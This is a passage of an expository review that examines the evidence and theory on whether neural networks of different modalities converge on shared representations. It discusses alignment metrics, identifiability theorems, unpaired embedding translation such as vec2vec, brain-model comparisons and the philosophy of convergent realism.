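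Huh and colleagues' main result concerned skill at predicting text, so benchmarks close to text prediction are the most relevant to it. On these, the trend partly continues in newer models, though Koepke and colleagues give these benchmarks less weight because recent models are nearing the maximum score. Huh and colleagues also reported a link between agreement and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but that link does not extend to newer models. When agreement is measured with CKA and RSA, corrected for chance, the trend does not continue even on the text-prediction benchmarks.

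The plateau may come partly from the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative enough. This makes sense if many captions in the original test describe little of the picture. When a caption gives only the name of a village, for example, even an excellent language model can't tell whether the photograph shows a church or a bridge. The plateau on the Wikipedia captions is therefore weak evidence that convergence has stopped.

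### How far do better captions help?

Real images and texts rarely match one-to-one, although the mathematics of the hypothesis assumes they do. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 computer-generated captions for each image, and another with 12 generated images for each text. As they added captions or images, the neighbour score fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match.

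The fall is not good evidence against convergence. If a collection contains 12 pictures of a scene but only one text description of it, the nearest neighbours of each picture are other pictures of that scene, while those of the text must describe other scenes. Koepke and colleagues accept that this is a weakness of the score. When they adjusted the number of neighbours to how crowded each area was, and treated all records of one scene as a single item, the score remained stable.

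Their test of longer captions is more informative. They had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by type of object. Twelve language models then processed the descriptions. The models' agreement with DINOv2 rose with description length, as Huh and colleagues had found, but stopped rising between 100 and 250 words.

At that point, agreement was still lower than it is between vision models. On RSA, vision models from the same family scored about 0.95 with each other, and DINOv2 scored about 0.82 with its successor, DINOv3. Koepke and colleagues use the agreement between such pairs as a ceiling for how much to expect.

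| Measure | Agreement between vision and language, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pairs of photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, pairs within one class | 77–85% |

CKA gives the most favourable result because it depends mostly on a few main directions. Koepke and colleagues showed this by rebuilding the representations from only their strongest directions. With three directions, the RSA between vision and language models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the rest, while agreement between networks of the same modality did not fall. The weaker directions therefore contain structure that models of the same modality share with each other but not with models of the other modality.

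Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities agree on categories but arrange the items within each category differently. The figures only partly support this. If the disagreement were mainly within categories, agreement within categories should be furthest from the ceiling. Instead, it is closer to the ceiling than agreement over all pairs, and about as close as agreement between the average vectors of categories, which was 0.79 when the lowest-scoring pair of vision models reached 0.94. The gap is largest for the ranking of all pairs, which also involves comparisons such as whether a particular dog is closer to a cat than a particular van is to a bus.

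They also argue that the remaining gap comes from how the representations are organised, not from missing information, because longer captions stop helping. But the gains could also stop because the later sentences of a description add little that a vision model represents. Even a 500-word text doesn't record the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The ceiling raises a separate problem, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 share a modality and have similar training methods, whereas a vision model and a language model usually differ in both. The experiments with JEPAs showed that the choice of training pairs alone affects agreement, so some of the gap may come from how the networks learn rather than from the difference between pictures and words.

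### Which sense of "converging" survives?

The best-supported form of convergence is that stronger language models group things into broad categories more like vision models do. This holds for the models in the 2024 study after correction for width and depth, and in a collection of a million items if the neighbourhoods are large enough. For newer models, whether it holds appears to depend on the captions and on how researchers measure skill.

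There is no comparable evidence that vision and language models are approaching the same fine-grained arrangement of inputs. Networks of the same modality share much of this detail, but they often share training data and methods too. It is still unclear whether whole kernels are slowly becoming more similar, because the answer depends on which layers are compared and how the vectors are prepared.

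Koepke and colleagues thank Isola in their paper for discussing the objections with them. Huh and colleagues conjectured that agreement between models is limited when the records they learn from share only part of their information. The coarse agreement that researchers now observe is compatible with such a limit. If it holds, vision and language models could keep improving without ever reaching the single shared kernel of the idealised world.

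## Must networks that predict equally well represent the world in the same way?

Networks might resemble one another only because people build them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people, and that designs suited to the available chips tend to succeed. Convergence is more than a product of these choices only if learning itself pushes networks towards the same representation. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could do this.

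### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

The multitask scaling hypothesis starts from the idea that every task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can rely on fur, wheels or size. If it must also tell cats from dogs and judge how far away they are, fewer representations will work. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, count next-word prediction as many tasks at once, so they expect it to rule out many representations.

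The argument that more tasks leave fewer workable representations assumes that the remaining ones are alike, but a smaller set of solutions need not be more similar. The condition x > 0 has infinitely many solutions, all positive, while x² = 4 has only two, 2 and −2, which have opposite signs. Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to systems with many tasks. A program that only keeps a car in its lane may do best with a shortcut that has little to do with the rest of the world.

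The capacity hypothesis holds that larger networks are more likely to converge because they can compute more functions, and so are more likely to be able to compute the best one. It assumes that a best representation exists, that training can find it, and that different training methods have similar optima. The last assumption fails for JEPAs and contrastive learners, whose ideal kernels differ. Size may not be enough either. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that the vectors used in practice have at most about 4,000 entries, while a PMI table would cover billions of items. Vectors this short can reproduce the table only if its structure is much simpler than its size suggests, and the paper reports no known evidence that it is.

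Even two networks with the same outputs could work differently inside. A network with a million parameters might detect dogs quite differently from one with a billion. Huh and colleagues' simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to explain why such networks would still converge. It holds that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that larger ones are biased more strongly. The bias may come from the network itself or from an added penalty such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. For this to produce convergence, the same solutions must be simple for different networks. Shuffling the pixels in images of faces makes the faces much harder for convolutional networks to learn, but it might not for networks of another design.

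### What many tasks can force

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a version of the multitask argument. In their setting, a few hidden quantities, such as the ripeness and size of a fruit, describe the state of the world. A system receives several noisy readings of these quantities, scrambled by a one-to-one function, and answers yes-or-no questions about them. Each question asks whether the quantities lie on a given side of a straight boundary. The system is optimal if it gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question.

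These probabilities give more information than the answers. Suppose the system gives an 84% probability that the fruit's ripeness is above zero on some scale. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the system's best estimate of the ripeness is one standard error above zero, which is 0.1 if the standard error is 0.1. A probability of 98% would put the estimate about two standard errors above zero.

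Suppose the second question is whether 0.6 × ripeness + 0.8 × size is above zero, and the system answers 98%. The weighted sum must then be about 0.2, which gives a size of 0.175. In general, let each row of a matrix C hold the direction of one boundary, let b hold the boundaries' offsets, and let Y hold the system's probabilities after t readings with noise σ. The best estimate of the hidden quantities is

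μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ [(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Y) + b]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. An optimal system must have this estimate somewhere in its internal state, because anyone could calculate it from the system's outputs. There must be at least as many questions as hidden quantities, and the boundaries must point in enough different directions. There must also be some noise. Without it, every probability would be 0% or 100%, and the distances to the boundaries would be lost.

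If the outputs come from the internal state through the usual S-shaped function, a linear probe can approximately recover the estimate. Vafidis and colleagues also prove that with many random questions, the hidden quantities are represented along nearly perpendicular directions. They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on tasks of this kind, and linear probes recovered the hidden quantities even for kinds of input missing from the training data.

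The theorem supports the multitask hypothesis, but how far it does so depends on the choice of tasks. It covers questions whose boundaries are straight, or nearly straight, in the hidden quantities. A system also doesn't have to keep information that its questions don't require. If no question concerns colour, one optimal system may store colour while another discards it, and their kernels will then differ.

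### Networks with identical predictions

Language models don't come with a list of hidden quantities, but we can still ask what follows if two of them make the same predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for networks that calculate probabilities from inner products:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summed over all possible answers y′

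For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. The embedding f(x) is the network's final representation of the text, and the unembedding g(y) is a vector for the token. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

The proof compares the probabilities of two answers, A and B. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum, so

ln [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = f(x) · (g(A) − g(B))

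If a second network with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must have the same value for both networks. Each pair of answers therefore gives one linear equation linking f(x) to f′(x). If the vectors have M entries, M independent equations determine f′(x) from f(x). The equations have the same coefficients for every input, so a single matrix converts all of one network's embeddings into the other's.

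Suppose there are only three possible next words, rain, snow and sun, and the vectors have two entries. In the first network, snow's vector minus rain's is (1, 0) and sun's minus rain's is (0, 1). In the second, these differences are (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the networks agree on every probability, their embeddings of two texts could be as follows.

| | Rain, snow, sun | Embedding in the first network | Embedding in the second network |
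|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 20%, 40%, 40% | (0.69, 0.69) | (0.35, 0.35) |
| Text 2 | 25%, 50%, 25% | (0.69, 0) | (0.35, −0.35) |

If the first network represents a text as (a, b), the second represents it as (a/2, b − a/2). This holds for both rows and for any other text. But the inner product of the two texts is 0.48 in the first network and 0 in the second, so the kernels differ although the predictions are identical.

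Roeder and colleagues call this linear identifiability, meaning that the predictions determine the embeddings up to an invertible linear map. Anything a linear probe can read from one network, another linear probe can read equally well from the other. But an invertible linear map can change similarities and nearest neighbours, so two language models with identical predictions could get a low neighbour score.

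The theorem requires diversity, meaning that the differences between the answers' vectors must span all M dimensions. If these differences all lay in a plane, a network could move an embedding at right angles to the plane without changing any probability. Diversity requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of around a thousand entries.

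The theorem requires both networks to choose from the same answers and use vectors of the same length, though their designs can differ. It therefore does not apply to a vision model and a language model that predict different things. It covers only the final representation, so earlier layers could differ more. In experiments with networks of the same kind, Roeder and colleagues found that final representations came closer to being linearly related with larger networks, more data and more training.

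### Networks with nearly identical predictions

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the theorem's conclusion can fail when the predictions are very close but not identical, at least when closeness means a small KL divergence.

Their construction rearranges clusters of inputs. For example, two networks might each sort pictures into four classes and place each class at a different compass point.

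| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | Car | Truck | Ship | Horse |
| Second network | Car | Truck | Horse | Ship |

The embeddings have length 1, and each label's vector has length ρ and points towards its own class. When shown a truck, both networks give "truck" the highest probability. The first gives "ship" a higher probability than "horse", because it places ships next to trucks and horses opposite them, while the second gives "horse" a higher probability than "ship". As ρ grows, the probability of "truck" rises in both networks, so the probabilities they disagree about get smaller.

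| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence (nats) | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 | 14.1 |

The embeddings don't change as ρ grows, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In the first network, the vectors for car and ship add up to zero. A linear map would keep that sum at zero, but in the second network the sum is (1, −1).

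In Nielsen and colleagues' example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. They measured linear similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is an invertible linear transformation of the other. The correlation stayed at 0.001 or below throughout. This is possible because the vectors have to change a great deal to produce errors about unlikely answers, but those errors barely affect the average loss.

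Something similar can happen in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier several times on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that networks with similar test loss can have different representations. However, the theorem concerns networks with nearly identical output distributions, and these two made noticeably different predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. Their embeddings also had only two dimensions, which limits how many classes can be neighbours. Ordinary networks have hundreds of dimensions, so the limit is weaker.

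#### A stricter kind of closeness

Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance between models' predictions that does limit how much their representations can differ. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, and takes the largest mismatch, so differences on unlikely answers count. If this distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M entries, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where 0 means a match. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so ε must be below 0.25 for embeddings with two entries and below 0.0005 for those with a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them.

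*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure. A network calculates an inner product, called a logit, for each possible answer, then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit distance is the root mean square difference between two networks' lists of logits, after shifting each list so that its average is zero. A small logit distance guarantees that the two networks' embeddings are close to linearly related. For the four classes of picture, the logit distance grows as ρ increases, while the KL divergence shrinks.

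KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither network ever gives an answer a probability below some minimum τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ 4 (ln τ)² / τ × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice, and show that a much better one is impossible. This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. In their experiments, linear probes recovered more of the teacher's concepts from students that matched the teacher's logits than from students that minimised the KL divergence.

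The 2025 paper offers some support for the capacity hypothesis. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to sort points in a plane by their angle, with twenty runs at each width from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. The wider networks were closer to one another on the stricter distance, and their representations were more alike. This was a toy problem, but the result suggests that training can favour similar representations even when a low loss alone doesn't guarantee them.

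### What training selects

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study this in a model simple enough to solve, the embedded deep linear network. Each trainable layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Fixed matrices before and after these layers stand in for the rest of a larger network:

output = M_out W_D … W₂ W₁ M_in x

The network's output depends only on the product of the trainable matrices W₁ to W_D. If one layer makes an invertible change and the next reverses it, such as doubling a feature and then halving it, the output stays the same. There are therefore infinitely many best solutions, and almost all have different kernels.

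The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few randomly chosen examples. Earlier theoretical work found that this has roughly the same effect as minimising

average loss + η × average squared gradient

where η is the step size. The gradient measures how strongly an example pulls on the weights. When the training labels contain noise, individual examples keep pulling even after the network has reached the lowest average loss. The second term favours the solutions where they pull least.

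Suppose a network has two input features and must output four times each of them. The features have equal variance, and the labels contain equal amounts of independent noise. If the hidden layer multiplies a feature by a, the next layer must multiply it by 4/a. The hidden layer could multiply the two features by 1 and 4, so that its kernel depends mostly on the second, or by 4 and 1, so that it depends mostly on the first. The gradient penalty is lowest when the hidden layer multiplies both by 2. Now suppose a second network receives the first feature magnified four times, as a crude stand-in for a different kind of data. The table compares the two networks' hidden layers under the gradient penalty and under weight decay.

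| What selects the solution | Strengths with the original features | Strengths with the first feature magnified |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 2 and 2 | 3.4 and 3.4 |
| Weight decay | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 |

Under the gradient penalty, both networks end up with equal strengths. Ziyin and Chuang ignore overall scale, so they count the two hidden layers as the same. They prove more generally that every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. This holds for networks of any depth, provided the layers are wide enough, and for any invertible linear distortion of the inputs.

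With weight decay, the second network continues to give the magnified feature more influence. Huh and colleagues list weight decay as a possible source of the simplicity bias that makes networks converge, but in this model it drives them apart. Ziyin and Chuang describe five other ways to break the match:

- the steps are infinitely small, so differences in the starting weights persist;
- the networks learn from differently transformed labels;
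- training stops at a solution that is not the best;
- each network's data contain features that the other's lack;
- the matching solution is so steep that steps of a finite size can't settle there.

Several of these conditions are common in practice. Many networks are trained with weight decay, and pictures and captions each contain details that the other lacks. A language model predicts words while a vision model may predict patches of a picture, so both their inputs and their labels differ. The proof also requires the label noise to be independent of the inputs. It identifies the solutions that minimise the approximate objective but doesn't show that SGD reaches them. However, experiments with deep linear networks have confirmed the match.

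Ziyin and Chuang argue that none of the three pressures explains their result. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple and need the same capacity. Their argument holds if simplicity is a property of the function. But if simplicity is a property of the weights, a preference for small gradients looks rather like a simplicity bias.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that the model is too simple. If all layers are the same up to rotation and scale, the trained network is equivalent to a single layer, but the layers of real networks do different things. Shi and colleagues also prove that, for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. When they tested networks that did not meet the assumptions of their theorems, the results contradicted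 several of their predictions.

### Similarity from shared attributes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* looks for the cause of alignment in the inputs instead. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network's vector for an object is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the object's attributes. Each object has only a few of the many possible attributes. The paper proposes that each object has the same attributes in every network, but that the weights, attribute vectors and random error differ between networks.

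An apple shares three attributes with a cherry (fruit, red and round) and one with a fire engine (red). A vision model may give "red" more weight than a language model does. The two models will then give different similarities between the apple and the fire engine, but both will place the apple closer to the cherry than to the fire engine. This would explain why networks match more closely on neighbours than on distances.

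To test the idea, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few active features out of thousands. They applied these to 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs, taken from text, image and text-image models. The neighbour scores were usually higher for the sparse features than for the original vectors, especially between models of different modalities.

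They also predicted that networks would agree less on things they had rarely seen. They divided English words into groups of 500 by frequency and compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. Agreement was lower for rarer words, and the drop was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the frequency. Sampling error follows the same pattern, so a word four times as rare would have twice the error. The trend remained when they compared only single-token words, or only words of one part of speech.

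The largest models in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models have. The account also assumes that different networks find the same attributes, without deriving this from how they learn.

### When can two agents translate their concepts?

We could require only that each latent (hidden) variable in one network's model of the world can be calculated from the latent variables in another's, which is weaker than requiring their vectors to match. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when this is guaranteed to be possible for two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables.

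Their answer involves two conditions. A long record of coin tosses, split in half, illustrates both. If the coin's bias is known, the first half gives no further information about the second, so the bias mediates between the halves. The bias is also redundant, because either half is enough to estimate it closely. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The number of heads in the first half is not a natural latent, because it can't be determined from the second half.

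Suppose Ann's latent variable mediates between the halves and Bob's can be read from either half. Once Ann's value is known, the first half gives no further information about the second. But if Bob's value were still uncertain, reading it from the first half would give information about the second, because the second half also determines Bob's value. Ann's value must therefore fix Bob's. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other. For example, Ann may think of the coin as having a 70% chance of heads and Bob as having odds of 7 to 3, and each can convert the other's figure.

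Wentworth and Lorell show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. But where no natural latent exists, two agents could predict equally well with concepts that don't translate. The theorem also doesn't show that neural networks use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations, so a system with a narrow internal channel should tend to send only that variable through it. Even then, two networks could encode the same bias in very different vectors, just as it can be written as a percentage or as odds.

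### The same output from a different organisation

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that representations improve as networks grow, citing Huh and colleagues as an example. They compared networks that had evolved through an open-ended search, each producing a single image, with networks trained through SGD to produce the same images. Each neuron's response across the image is itself a picture, so they could see what every neuron contributed.

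The networks produced the same outputs but were organised very differently inside. Kumar and colleagues call the representations of the SGD-trained networks fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network computes one thing in several unconnected pieces. For example, it might use separate parts of the network to draw the two eyes of a symmetrical face, instead of drawing one and mirroring it. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that adjusting the mouth also distorts the eyes. The evolved networks largely avoided both problems.

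*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the hypothesis in terms of the gap between observation and intervention. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still give different results when someone changes part of them. A test that checks only their outputs on that data would miss the difference.

The experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output with different internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about large models, because a network that only has to reproduce one image doesn't face the variety of tasks that Huh and colleagues' argument depends on. A network that had to draw thousands of faces might do so more efficiently by using the same machinery for both eyes. The experiment also compares networks produced in two different ways, whereas the measured convergence is mostly among networks trained by gradient descent. Those networks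 could all be fractured in similar ways, in which case they would resemble one another without being well organised. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have fractured representations too, but a single-image experiment can't establish this.

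## Does agreement between networks show that they are right about the world?

If two networks have the same kernel, a rotation turns one network's vectors into the other's. The rotation is easy to find from pairs of vectors that represent the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a program can sometimes learn to translate between networks without any such pairs. The researchers worked with text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search. They claim that networks with the same objective and the same kind of data end up similar enough to be translated this way, even if their designs and datasets differ. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

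### Translation without a dictionary

The program, called vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, computed from two sets of texts with no text in common. It learns to map both models' vectors into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Its training has four goals:

- realism: another network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones;
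- reconstruction: mapping a vector into the shared space and back should leave it unchanged;
- round trips: translating a vector into the other model's space and back should also leave it unchanged;
- preserved relations: translation should not change the inner products between vectors.

A translator's output can be realistic and still wrong. If recipes and football reports were equally common, a translator could swap them all and still produce a realistic collection. Round trips would not expose the swap, because translating back would restore the original texts. But recipes and football reports differ in how similar they are to other texts, so the swap would change the inner products. For one pair of models, the translator's accuracy was 91% with all four goals and 0% when either the round-trip goal or the goal of preserving relations was removed.

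To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated one model's vectors for 8,192 texts and checked how often the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the same text. They trained vec2vec on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Three of their five main models are based on the language model BERT, one on T5 and one on RoBERTa. They also tried CLIP, which learns from images and text.

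| Test | Accuracy, different bases | Accuracy, both based on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets (only 800 texts) | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 46–100% |
| Natural Questions, to or from CLIP | 0–72% | – |

The last column is weak evidence of convergence, because on Natural Questions the BERT-based models already matched 99–100% of the time without translation. Each network's axes are arbitrary, so networks trained from separate random starting values would not match like this. The three models presumably inherited their axes from the same trained BERT. Models with different base models matched 0% of the time without translation, so vec2vec did find a real correspondence between them.

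The translator, vec2vec, may have scored low on medical records because its training texts contained few medical terms. The CLIP test used only CLIP's text vectors, so it doesn't show that vec2vec can translate between pictures and words.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) is much simpler than vec2vec and works at least as well on Natural Questions. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by comparing the similarities among them. It repeats this 30 times, then describes every text by its similarity to the matched cluster centres. Texts with similar descriptions serve as approximate pairs. The method fits a rotation to these pairs, then refines it into a linear map that is close to a rotation and has an accuracy of 96–100%. This takes 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

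A rotation preserves all inner products, so this is better evidence for a shared kernel than a neighbour score. But the match is less close than one would expect from the accuracy. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Dar notes that subtracting each model's average vector lowers this figure. Afterwards, unrelated texts have an average similarity of about 0, so 0.5 is usually enough to pick out the right text.

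### When is there only one possible match?

Suppose a collection of texts has three topics, cookery, football and tax, which are equally common and equally far apart. There are six ways to match one model's three clusters with another's, and unpaired vectors give no reason to prefer any of them. If the topics instead make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the texts, only one of the six pairs each cluster with one of the same size.

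*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The match is unique if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of the data points preserves both their distances and their frequencies. Exact symmetry is rare, because an arbitrarily small change in the frequencies can destroy it. However, contrastive training pushes vectors towards an even spread over a sphere, which is symmetric under every rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for their JEPAs, the means and covariances of unpaired vectors can never determine the rotation between two networks, though finer structure can. Translation between real models must therefore rely on whatever unevenness remains, such as Dar's clusters.

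It also relies on both sets of texts coming from the same source. If one set came from newspapers and the other from hospitals, the proportions of topics would differ even if the models were identical.

Matching pictures with words is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, averaged a vision model's vectors for all images of a class, such as cats, and a language model's vectors for descriptions of the same class. They then hid which image class went with which text class. If X and Y are the two tables of similarities between classes, the task is to find the reordering π that minimises the total mismatch

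Σ ℓ(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j)), summed over all pairs of classes i and j

where ℓ measures the difference between two similarities. Ten classes can be ordered in 3.6 million ways and thirty in more than 10³², so even a leading commercial program failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes.

Schnaus and colleagues tested 33 vision models and 27 language models with a better search method, and found that matching worked for many sets of classes. Success depended heavily on the set, and they developed a way to select promising ones. Cats, dogs and aeroplanes are a difficult set, for example, because cats and dogs are close to each other and about equally far from aeroplanes. *Back into Plato's Cave* objects that such results come from small collections with tidy classes and don't extend to realistic data. Averaging also removes the differences within a class.

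Schnaus and colleagues also tested how much similarity depends on the correct pairing. The more they shuffled the classes, the lower the neighbour score became. They note in a footnote that this holds even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the inputs. For example, pictures of ships and aeroplanes both contain a lot of blue, and descriptions of both mention passengers.

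### Cells, simulated worlds and brains

Syrota and colleagues also matched two models of individual biological cells, each trained on different cells. Matching failed when they used the distances between the models' vectors, but worked when they traced the path between two vectors back to the original measurements and took its length there. Under their assumptions, these lengths are the same for any two models that give each data point its own vector and give neighbouring points neighbouring vectors, however the models were trained. The successful match therefore shows that the cell models preserved the structure of the same measurements, but not that they had converged on one kernel.

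In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict the results of actions. In each, a fixed image network turns video frames into vectors, and a predictor learns to calculate the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and the chosen action. All the predictors had the same design and learned the same five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. Only the image networks differed. They were DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, which are transformers, and ResNet, a convolutional network.

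After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually had lower neighbour scores with one another than their image networks did. By the tenth pass the scores had often risen, especially among the transformers. The predictors had not generally become more like their own image networks, so learning the same task must have produced some of the similarity between predictors. With further training, the scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

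The ResNet-based predictor remained the least similar to the others and did worst on four of the five tasks. But in the maze it reached the goal 76% of the time, about as often as predictors based on the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72–74%). So a model can do at least one task as well as other models even when its representation is quite different from theirs.

Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trainable networks as adapters. The table shows how often the combined predictors reached the goal in the maze and in a second navigation task, Wall.

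| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded every time in the maze and 86–90% of the time in Wall. The MAE model succeeded 88% of the time in the maze and 56% in Wall. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows to MAE's weakness at Wall, since an adapter can't supply information that the first half has lost. The successful combinations are good evidence that the two halves are compatible, although the adapters may account for some of the success.

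Comparisons with the human brain are less direct. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through blood flow. In 22 of them, researchers gave a person and a network the same material, fitted a linear map from the network's representations to the person's brain activity, and measured how well the map predicted that activity. Antonello and colleagues found that the predictions improved with the logarithm of the network's size. But when Lin and colleagues corrected for the performance of untrained networks of the same design and width, the advantage of larger networks shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a network trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already predicted brain activity nearly as well as networks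 trained on billions.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis overall, which seems too generous. A fitted linear map can ignore most of a network's vector and rescale the rest, so it can predict brain activity well even if the network's kernel differs from the brain's. Brains are also not an independent check on language models, because people wrote the texts the models were trained on.

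### When is agreement evidence of accuracy?

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if networks tend to make different mistakes when they are wrong. Suppose two networks each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has 99 wrong answers. If the networks err independently and at random, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one only 0.04% of the time, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly correct. But if both copy their answers from the same encyclopaedia, they always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time.

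Real networks fall somewhere in between, partly because they share training data. The texts used to train vec2vec did not overlap, but the models it translates between had overlapping training data, since BERT and RoBERTa both learned from Wikipedia. Diffusion models trained on separate halves of a photograph collection agreed much less when the halves had different average statistics, which shows that shared properties of the data can produce agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that language models agree more on common words, but either the world or shared data could explain this, because common words give each model more evidence about both the world and the same writing habits.

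Captions are another possible source of agreement, because a language model that trains on them learns indirectly from the images. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Herbst and colleagues report that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than vision-language models trained explicitly to match images with text. People still influence both kinds of data, because they tend to photograph the things they write about.

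Networks also agree partly because researchers build them with the same aims. The text-embedding models are all meant to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers only networks with the same objective. The ResNet results suggest that shared design also contributes to the agreement.

Comparing text with pictures removes some of these causes, because the two have different quirks. The agreement that remains is mostly coarse, and it may not concern the probabilities of events at all. In the sheep example, a language model could learn the share of black sheep in the texts (61%) and a vision model the share in the photographs (5%). Both could still place black sheep closer to white sheep than to trucks, and their neighbour score could be perfect despite the different shares.

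### The lesson of the ether

Huh and colleagues compare their idea to convergent realism. The best-known argument for that view comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The equivalent argument for networks is that vision and language models would be unlikely to predict so well and organise things so similarly unless both were modelling the same reality.

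Larry Laudan attacked this argument in 1981 with a list of successful theories whose central entities do not exist. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists agreed that light was a wave in a substance called the ether. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory correctly implied that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot in the middle. There is no ether, so neither the theory's success nor the physicists' agreement showed that it was true.

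John Worrall replied in 1989 that Fresnel had been partly right, because Fresnel's equations survived in the later electromagnetic theory of light even though the ether did not. According to Worrall's structural realism, successful theories get the relations between things right even when they are wrong about the things themselves. This reply suits the Platonic hypothesis well, since a kernel contains only relations. But physicists tested Fresnel's equations with new experiments on light, whereas the predictions of a network trained on a fixed set of texts can only be checked against more text. The network's success is therefore evidence about relations within the texts.

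### Is shared structure enough?

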